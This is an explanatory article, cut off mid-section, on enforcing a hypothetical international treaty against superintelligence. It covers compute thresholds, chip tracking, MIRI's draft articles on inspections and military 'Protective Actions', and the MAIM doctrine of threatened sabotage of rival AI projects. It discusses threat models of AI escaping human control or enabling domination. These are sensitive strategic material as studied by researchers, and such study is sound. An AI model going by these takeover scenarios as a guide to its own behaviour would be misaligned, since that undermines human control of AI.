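# Enforcing an international treaty on advanced AI: from diplomatic protest to military force

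## What a treaty on advanced AI would forbid, and the possible responses to a breach

An international treaty on advanced AI would be an agreement among states to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Most drafts are meant to prevent superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or to delay it until researchers know how to control it. Enforcement is what states do when another state breaks the treaty, leaves it or never signs, and it can range from a diplomatic note to an air strike. No treaty of this kind is in force, but governments have tried nearly all of these enforcement methods in disputes over nuclear, biological and missile programmes.

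### International agreements on AI in December 2026

The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how capable AI systems can be or how much computing power goes into them.

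The Council of Europe's convention on AI has not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The October 2026 entry in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification. It came from the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council and so does not count towards the three. The law of treaties already obliges signatories not to defeat the convention's purpose before they ratify it. But even in force, the convention would give its parties few means of enforcement. Its conference of parties would interpret the text and monitor its application, and according to Portfolio would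 be neither a court nor a sanctions authority.

In the United States, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, not for ASI.) The one-page text calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors.

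The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they arranged a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*; Trump told reporters at the time that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". After meeting Xi Jinping again in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according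 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, which has grown to 37 members, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), and the next AI summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that appeared in Greek translation, the political scientist Robert Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between China and the United States on the pace of AI, and proposes a new standard-setting body as the realistic short-term step.

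### What the drafts would restrict

The detailed drafts come from researchers and campaigners, not foreign ministries. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a notice that its drafters are not well versed in international law and mean it as an illustration.

Nearly all the drafts start from the training run, the computation that produces an AI model or makes an existing one more capable. Most would leave inference, the running of a finished model to answer questions or do work, largely unrestricted. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which the treaty forbids a run or requires approval for it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten,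 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. These are mostly lower than the thresholds in domestic rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a reporting rule under President Biden began at 10²⁶.

A current AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 30 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days. A violator must therefore assemble many working chips, which other states have some chance of noticing. Once it has them, it could finish a forbidden run of that size in less than two weeks, so a response that takes months to organise would come too late to stop it.

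For this reason the stricter drafts also cover the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that regards ASI as a threat to human survival. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use, beginning with whether they are training new models or running old ones. More than two dozen academics published a different design in October 2026, which would change the chips themselves. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the idea in *There is Still Time to Stall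 the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

Some drafts restrict research too. A cap on compute does not stop progress, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to go on improving under a cap and accepts this. Scher and colleagues do not, and would prohibit research that advances towards ASI or makes the treaty harder to verify. Checking compliance with such a ban is much harder than counting chips. They propose several methods, including interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

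Some proposals stop short of a complete ban. Scholefield and colleagues would allow large training runs under audit, with a network of national AI safety institutes empowered to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Others would reserve the largest runs for a single international laboratory. A breach is any failure, small or large, to keep a treaty obligation, so what counts as one depends on the treaty. Under a ban it may be the training run itself, under an audit treaty it may be refusing to pause when the auditors order it, and under chip rules it may be keeping a warehouse of undeclared hardware.

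### Why compute is the usual thing to count

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute therefore works as a first filter for dangerous systems, but its practical advantages matter more for enforcement. Frontier training needs thousands of costly, specialised chips, which are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. This makes compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier work on compute governance.

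The alternatives look worse. Training data quality has no standard measure, and a model's design is hard to express as a number. Tests of what a model can do would come closest to measuring what people fear, but Scholefield and colleagues report that such tests are still immature, because small changes in the wording of a question can shift the result and nobody can anticipate every dangerous use.

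Compute is still only a proxy. Scaling laws are patterns in past data and may not hold. Experts also disagree about whether the count should include computation after the initial training, such as fine-tuning or the extra computation a model uses while answering. Because algorithms improve, a threshold that is safely low when the treaty is signed may be too high a few years later. One proposal would have the parties review the threshold every year, and some researchers think every couple of months would be better. If the threshold changes that often, a state accused of a breach has more room to argue about which limit applied at the time.

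All of this depends on verification, the means by which states check that others are keeping the treaty. To track chips, states could combine supply-chain records, power consumption data, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Arms control offers a partial precedent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". That is true of the model, which is a file anyone can copy, but less true of the data centre where it is trained.

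### The range of responses

If verification turns up a breach, or a strong suspicion of one, the other parties have a choice of responses. In rough order of severity, with an example of each:

1. Protest. In July 2014 the United States declared publicly that Russia had tested a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.
2. A demand for explanation. In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union to account for an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, which it suspected came from a banned weapons programme. Moscow blamed tainted meat.
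3. A special inspection, outside the routine ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked North Korea in 1993 for access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused.
4. Suspension of benefits. In 2002 an international consortium stopped the fuel oil it had been sending North Korea under a deal to freeze its reactors. Under an AI treaty the benefit might be access to shared computing for permitted uses.
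5. Sanctions, meaning economic or travel restrictions meant to change a state's conduct. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 over Iran's nuclear programme.
6. A chip cut-off. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, as The Straits Times reported. It did so as a competitor, not to enforce a treaty.
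7. Referral to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in 2006.
8. Covert sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010.
9. Seizure. In 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and took centrifuge parts off it.
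10. A military strike. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

The order is approximate. A referral is a mild step in itself, and its consequences depend on the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each hold a veto. A chip cut-off is a lighter measure if the target can make its own chips. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips within a year of earlier US controls.

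Finke describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could respond to a breach by withholding its key and halting the violator's development. This response has no counterpart in older treaties, and nobody has built such a system. Without it, in his view, great powers would have little material reason to comply, and a violation would mainly damage their reputation.

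### Casus belli and the UN Charter

In older European practice, a broken treaty could be a casus belli, an event that a state treats as justifying war. In August 1914 German troops entered Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed by treaty in 1839, and Britain declared war the same day. People argued about whether Britain was wise to fight, but they agreed that a state might go to war over such a breach.

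The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions: self-defence against an armed attack, and action that the Security Council authorises. A government that wants to bomb a data centre must therefore justify the strike under one of those exceptions. Showing that the treaty was important and the breach serious is not enough, and a training run does not look much like an armed attack. The novelty of AI does not create another exception. The International Court of Justice has affirmed that the ban on force applies to all weapons, whatever the technology behind them, as an article on the legal site Just Security points out. Casus belli survives as a political term, and governments may still announce in advance what they would fight over, but such an announcement does not make the use of force lawful.

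### Cheating, withdrawing and never joining

Most people imagine a breach as cheating by a party to the treaty. The law supports enforcement in this case because the state accepted the obligation and broke it. If the breach is grave enough to count as material, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty. They may also take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. Proving the breach is difficult because the accused state will deny it, and the evidence may come from spies whose governments do not want to reveal it.

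A party might withdraw without breaking any rule. Many arms treaties let a state leave if it gives notice and names the extraordinary events that led it to leave. A member could therefore build data centres while complying with the limits, then start a large training run once its notice has expired. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members can leave in time if an outsider is catching up. But the remaining parties would then have only four months to respond to a member that leaves in bad faith. The legal status of a withdrawal can also be disputed, as it still is for North Korea, which announced its exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

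A treaty binds only the states that join it. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear tests in 1998 did not breach it. But a single state outside an AI treaty could cause it to fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect that the two countries could bring in nearly every other state, using sanctions where persuasion fails. If they are wrong, the treaty's survival would depend on coercing states that never agreed to it, and the legal basis for coercion is weakest against those states.

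### Four views of enforcement

The MIRI draft addresses this problem by authorising force in the treaty itself. Other writers rely on deterrence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival powers would threaten to disable any project aimed at dominance through AI, whether or not a treaty forbids it. Another approach is to use inspections, sanctions and control of the chip supply, but not force. Some sceptics think states would keep a good treaty without enforcement, while others think no enforcement could work.

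Part of the disagreement is legal, over whether any breach could make an attack lawful and whether states can agree in advance which breaches deserve which response. The rest is empirical, over how often sanctions and air strikes have stopped banned weapons programmes and whether a data centre is an easier or harder target than a reactor.

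## The case for writing the use of force into the treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, believe that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a ban that leaves out one country protects nobody, and governments must be ready to destroy a data centre that violates it. MIRI's draft agreement puts this view into treaty articles with deadlines, conditions and limits.

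### Why a ban would need force behind it

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a post of 13 April 2026, Yudkowsky argues that AI differs from most harmful things, where partial limits do partial good. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but shutting down 5% of AI research would give everyone slightly longer to live rather than save 5% of lives. If large data centres were legal only in Iceland, he argues, one there could still produce the superintelligence that kills people everywhere else. Removing a single company or researcher would change little, because competitors would buy the chips and someone else would make the same discovery a few months later.

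A government that accepts this reasoning doesn't need to be threatened to keep it from building ASI. Scher and colleagues want military action available as a last resort against governments that reject it and expect the winner of the race to gain wealth and power. A government that wants ASI badly enough will endure sanctions, as North Korea did to get nuclear weapons, whereas an air strike would stop it from getting ASI.

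Yudkowsky compares this with domestic law. The state will eventually use force against someone who refuses to pay taxes, but anyone can avoid that by paying. He wants enforcement of an AI treaty to be equally predictable, so that a government can avoid attack by not building forbidden data centres and, ideally, nobody ever fires a missile. He also uses the comparison to reject private violence. Someone had recently thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky argues that, whatever the attacker's morals, such attacks could not save anyone because AI development would continue without Altman.

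A commenter on the post objected that states often use force capriciously, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why predictable punishment must come from states. The objection is stronger between countries than within one, because courts can usually review a tax authority's decisions, while a government that bombs a foreign data centre may never have to defend its decision before a judge.

The case also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A Lawfare review found the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. Scher and colleagues think a ban is justified at much lower odds than Yudkowsky's, since governments do not accept a 10% chance of extinction from anything else. But that figure describes the danger from AI development as a whole. A president deciding whether to bomb one data centre has to multiply the chance that this project leads to ASI by the chance that ASI would cause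 extinction. If these are 1% and 50%, the strike removes a 0.5% risk of extinction, but it might create a similar risk of nuclear war if the target belongs to a nuclear power. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models with more than ten times the compute the draft would permit, and none was superintelligent.

Yudkowsky thinks a tolerated violation would destroy the arrangement that protects everyone, so the risk to weigh is the collapse of the whole ban. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, which is why they set the limit low. This is a good argument for enforcing the ban, but it does not settle whether to carry out a particular strike, because a strike that started a war between the treaty's leading members would also end the treaty.

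### From the TIME article to the MIRI draft

Yudkowsky first set out the proposal in TIME magazine in March 2023. He wrote that governments should track every AI chip sold, cap the compute used in training and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes on data centres. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he replies that a conventional missile would be enough and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first should stand. The risk he would accept is nuclear retaliation by the target.

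His example in 2026 is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that they would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond by starting a nuclear war it could not survive, but he would not let that risk prevent the strike.

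The 2025 book made the same proposal to a wider public. In passages quoted in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, it calls for an international coalition to use "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" against rogue data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025. The team argues that states that come to see ASI as a mortal danger may attack each other's projects even without a treaty, and that an agreement with inspections and a procedure for disputes gives them other steps to try before using force.

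### Article XI: complaint, inspection and finding

The procedure begins when a party that suspects another of a breach simultaneously notifies the accused state, the agreement's governing body (the Executive Council), and the director-general of its technical staff. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days. Five days is short for diplomacy but not for a training run, and Scher and colleagues think it may be too long.

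If the complaining state is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council approves, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused and the accuser must accept the inspectors, and no country has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The Council can also ask the technical staff for more documents, hold closed sessions with experts and propose a settlement.

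The Council then decides whether the accused broke the agreement. If so, it has four measures available:

- require extra monitoring or new restrictions on the violator's AI activities;
- require the violator to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that members take Protective Actions under Article XII.

The Council has no forces of its own, so if a violator ignores an order to surrender its chips, other states must decide how to respond. Article XI also sets no deadline for the Council's ruling, so a complaint whose first steps take hours and days could then wait for weeks.

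### Article XII: what a state may do, and when it must stop

Under the draft, a member may take Protective Action against forbidden AI development, such as hacking a project's computers, intercepting or seizing its chips, disabling its facilities or bombing its hardware. The member needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing ASI in violation of the agreement's main rules, or is about to, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. The target may be a member or a non-member. Article XII bases this permission on an ambitious reading of the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

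The draft's definitions make an attempt to build ASI easier to prove in one case. AI development that exceeds the training limits without approval automatically counts as such an attempt, so an accuser has to show how large the training run was but not what anyone intended by it. Other breaches carry no such presumption. A hidden store of chips would justify force only with some evidence that its owner was pursuing ASI. Refusing an inspection is not among the violations that can trigger Article XII, although other governments would surely treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

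Under the article, members should use force only after trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But they may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that has just discovered a large training run in progress could nearly always claim that its situation was time-sensitive, so the exception may cover most of the cases the article was written for.

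The permitted aims are narrow. An attacker may not use the operation to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military objectives, and it may not permanently occupy land. It must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". At the start, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, states the conditions for stopping and promises to stop once they are met.

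A Protective Action ends as soon as one of three things happens: the agreement's institutions certify that the forbidden work has stopped, the target surrenders or destroys the chips and lets others verify this, or the attacker decides for itself that the threat has passed.

Members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They agree that it is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. The promise also binds the target if it is a member, so a government whose data centre has been destroyed would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. Afterwards the Council reviews the operation. If it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can apply the measures in Article XI to the attacker.

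Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet sabotage, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These show that states do attack weapons programmes. Article XII is unusual because states that join the treaty accept that others may attack theirs, which the target had not done in any of these cases.

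### Article XV: leaving without escaping

A member that wants to leave must cite extraordinary events, as under many arms treaties, and give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must move its larger clusters of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. This is meant to leave the state unable to build dangerous AI on the day it leaves. Scher and colleagues write that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

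Article XII continues to apply after the year is over. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, on which the Security Council imposed sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This comparison supports only part of their proposal. The sanctions came from a body with authority over every UN member, while Article XV would leave a state that had left the treaty open to attack by any single state that remained in it.

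Under the draft, a government would thus gain little by leaving or refusing to join. Outsiders would have no right to own chips that could be used to build ASI, and they would face the same threat of force as members. The arrangement is weakest against a state that leaves because it wants to use its chips. That state would have to give them up before leaving, and if it refused, the other members would again have to rely on Article XII. Scher and colleagues mention remote kill switches as a further safeguard but leave them out of the text.

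### Open threats and unspoken ones

Arms treaties do not usually mention the use of force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no threat of force, though governments have attacked nuclear sites several times since it took effect. Scher and colleagues accept that an AI agreement could also omit the threat, but they give two reasons for including it. Deterrence is central to their plan, and it works better when everyone understands the consequences of cheating. Mentioning force in the treaty also lets them set limits on it.

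*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also argues from history that wars often begin because one side fails to predict that the other will fight. Yudkowsky cites an interpretation in which Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite language of British diplomacy for weakness. Yudkowsky thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake over Kuwait in 1990.

The Kuwait example fits his point better than the Polish one. A week before Iraq invaded, the American ambassador told Saddam that the United States took no position on Arab border disputes, and a plain warning might have changed his mind. Neville Chamberlain, by contrast, announced Britain's promise to Poland in Parliament in March 1939, and the two countries signed an alliance a week before the war. But Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before, and Hitler had reason to doubt that it would fight this time.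 Clear wording can help a violator understand which acts are meant to bring a military response, but it does much less to persuade him that the response will come.

Article XII also commits nobody to act, since it provides only that members "may" take Protective Actions. Article I requires members only to assist reasonable measures against outsiders or not to impede them, so a member could comply by doing nothing. A government planning to cheat could not tell from the agreement whether anyone would attack. This falls well short of Yudkowsky's own standard that enforcement must be uniform and reliable everywhere. A firm duty would deter better, but few governments would sign a treaty that obliged them to bomb a nuclear power. Even NATO's mutual defence clause lets each ally choose the action it thinks necessary.

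The training limit could also change during a run. If delay would create a security risk, the director-general may change the limit immediately, for up to 30 days, before the Council approves the change. A run that was legal when it started could then become a presumed attempt to build ASI. This power may be necessary in a field that changes so fast, but it makes the use of force harder to predict and avoid. A short grace period for runs already approved would help.

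Writing the threat of force into the treaty also has diplomatic drawbacks. If governments publish the threat and then tolerate a violation, they lose more credibility than if they had said nothing. Some states might also join an agreement with inspections and sanctions but refuse one that permits attacks on their own territory. But leaving force out of the treaty would not remove the danger of attack, since governments have bombed suspected weapons sites without any treaty clause permitting it. The better of the two reasons for openness is therefore the second, that it allows limits on force, though its value depends on whether states would obey those limits.

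### Acting before the Council has ruled

Article XII does not require a state to complain first or to wait for the Council. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines in Article XI will make governments willing to wait, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

A state that has already decided to attack also has reasons to skip the complaint, because a formal notice gives the accused five days to strengthen its air defences, copy the model to another site or move its most valuable chips. But a government that attacks without warning will find it harder to show afterwards that force was necessary. That may be enough to restrain a government that cares about the Council's review, though it would restrain a frightened one less.

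Every member has this permission, including long-standing rivals. Under Article XII, India and Pakistan could each bomb a data centre in the other country based on their own intelligence. The United States and China at least have large intelligence services, and the draft gives both everything the technical staff learn. Smaller members would have the same right to act but less information.

A stricter design would let a state use force on its own only while a dangerous training run was in progress and the Council had failed to rule within, say, 48 hours. The draft has no such condition. Adding one would slow enforcement, which is presumably why a group that expects ASI to kill everyone would be reluctant to do so.

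### When the violator sits on the Council

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and according to MIRI it may never have more. It acts by consensus. The draft does not require a member to recuse itself when the Council considers that member's conduct, so either country could block any decision against itself.

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a forbidden training run in western China. The United States complains, and China replies within five days that the building is a weather-modelling centre. The United States then asks for a challenge inspection, which needs the Council's consensus, and China refuses. Because its other decisions also need consensus, the Council cannot find that China broke the agreement, order it to surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The same would happen if China accused the United States,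 and could happen if either country wanted to protect a third country that had been accused.

Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention has the opposite default. Under it, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Copying this rule would not be enough to repair the MIRI draft. Recusal works for chemical weapons because that Council has 41 members, but if the accused had to abstain on a Council of two, the accuser would decide alone.

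The version of the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer to a solution. Its Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and it decides by majority without vetoes. This Council could order an inspection in China or condemn an American air strike, but it could not make either country obey, and both might refuse to join an organisation that could outvote them. Scher and colleagues chose a two-country Council that reflects where power over AI lies, and they think a small one can adapt the rules more quickly. The disadvantage for other members is that those two countries could amend the agreement for everyone, including its rules on force, whereas the book's version lets any member block an amendment.

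If the Council were deadlocked, the United States and China would still have their own intelligence services, which are expected under the draft to monitor compliance independently, and each would still have the right to act under Article XII. An American president who was convinced that China was cheating could attack a nuclear power, tolerate the violation or restart American AI development. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might weigh a rival's secret project against abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves. In a lawful exit, which would take 12 months, the United States would lose its large chip clusters, so a president who chose to race would probably break the agreement instead. The Council could work much as designed against smaller states whenever Washington and Beijing agreed, but in a dispute between them, the two countries would be left to watch each other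 and threaten attack.

### Immunity from reprisal, and the danger of pretexts

Banning reprisals makes sense because a justified strike on a data centre could otherwise lead to a series of counter-strikes, and the attempt to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. But a state that wants to hurt a rival for other reasons could also try to use the ban to attack without facing retaliation, by describing its target as an illegal AI project.

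The draft addresses this worry in several ways. The attacker must have credible evidence, respond proportionately and publicly commit to stopping. It may not pursue regime change or territory. The promise not to retaliate covers only "measured" actions that satisfy Article XII, so an attack on a false pretext would not be protected. Any member can file a complaint about misuse, and the Council must review each operation.

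These safeguards would expose a crude pretext, especially if an attacker claimed to have found illegal training in a data centre that the technical staff already monitored. They are weaker for a secret site, where most of the evidence may come from the attacker's own spies. The public statement must name the targets and the purpose but need not include evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. Article XII would have ruled out that invasion because it overthrew a government, but it might have allowed a bombing campaign based on the same mistaken intelligence if the attackers found the intelligence credible.

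Desert Fox, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, shows how hard it would be to enforce the limits on the aims of an attack. American and British aircraft struck Iraqi missile plants, but also Republican Guard barracks and the headquarters of the security services. Washington argued that these units helped to hide and protect the banned weapons. Critics thought the purpose was to weaken Saddam's hold on power. Under Article XII, both sides could make the same arguments about an attack on a country's air defences, power stations or cyber command, any of which might protect or supply a forbidden data centre.

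The wording causes a smaller problem, which negotiators could easily fix. In the version that accompanies the book, parties "shall not" undertake reprisals and force "shall be" strictly limited. Scher and colleagues state the same rules in the present tense, so parties "do not" undertake reprisals. Treaty lawyers normally use "shall" to mark a binding duty, and a government accused of abusing Article XII could exploit the difference.

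The promise not to retaliate would probably protect attackers less than its critics fear and prevent fewer wars than its drafters hope, because it applies only if the strike met the conditions of Article XII. Immediately after a strike, each side would judge that for itself, and a government that believed the evidence against it was false would consider itself free to retaliate. Only the Council could settle the matter for the other members. It could call for sanctions on an attacker only if the United States and China both agreed, so either country could block such a call against itself.

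## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that even without a treaty, the United States and China are approaching a standoff in which each threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They argue that it could be fairly stable because a government that expected sabotage would not bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

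### Why a rival would not wait

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues ask what China would do if the United States gathered its chips and researchers at a desert site to build a superintelligence. If the Americans lost control of it, China would be in as much danger as everyone else. If they kept control, they might learn to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or to shoot down any missile fired in reply, in which case China's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so Beijing would have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. Washington would have the same reason if China were ahead.

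A lead of a few months in an ordinary technology is not worth a war, but Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is different because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. A developer with one AI that could do first-rate research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a small lead could quickly become decisive. They therefore treat the start of a recursion as a bid for dominance.

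Promises of good behaviour would not reassure a rival, because a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could break them without fear of the consequences. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney considers an alternative in which the United States trains its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of any successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would constrain itself so tightly.

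If each government understands the other's position, neither should want to spend tens of billions of dollars on a project that its rival will disable. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough to make the threat believable, because the data centres are conspicuous and most AI companies are poorly protected against foreign intelligence services. They expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, much as mutual assured destruction discouraged nuclear attack.

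### From espionage to air strikes

The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder, on which a government starts with the mildest step and goes higher only if that fails:

- espionage against the rival's developers;
- covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or stealing the finished model;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
- physical strikes on the same targets;
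- wider hostilities, including threats to things unconnected with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, and they propose several ways to keep a dispute from escalating that far. Governments would describe the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would improve their cyber weapons to rely less on missiles. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and admit inspectors, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. AI systems might eventually do the inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its code.

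Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Leaving data centres exposed is a strange thing to ask of a country that regards AI as the source of its future power. AI projects would also have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to see inside and interfere, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

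### No breach required

A treaty's enforcers must show that someone has broken a rule, whereas under MAIM a government needs only to conclude that a rival's project threatens its survival. The United States could keep every agreement it had signed and still face sabotage because its lead had grown too large, while a country that hid a few hundred chips in breach of a treaty might face none.

The threat of sabotage applies equally to treaty members, former members and states that never joined, so no state can escape it by staying out. It needs no long negotiation, and no veto can block it. But the attacker alone decides whether an attack is justified, without even the limits that the MIRI draft places on Protective Actions. The political scientists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks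 and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the bid for total power is the coercive act. Their reply holds only if the attacker is right that the project is such a bid. A state that had signed a treaty and then broken it would have weaker grounds for complaint, because it would have accepted the limit itself.

MAIM would also forbid less than MIRI wants. Hendrycks has written, in answer to critics, that the danger to a state lies in the gap between its AI and its rival's rather than in how capable either is. If the United States and China advanced towards superintelligence side by side, neither would be about to dominate the other, and the main motive for sabotage would weaken. One of them could still lose control of its AI, but a government would have to fear that outcome, and not only domination, before it sabotaged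 a rival that was merely keeping pace.

### Whether a rival could see the danger coming

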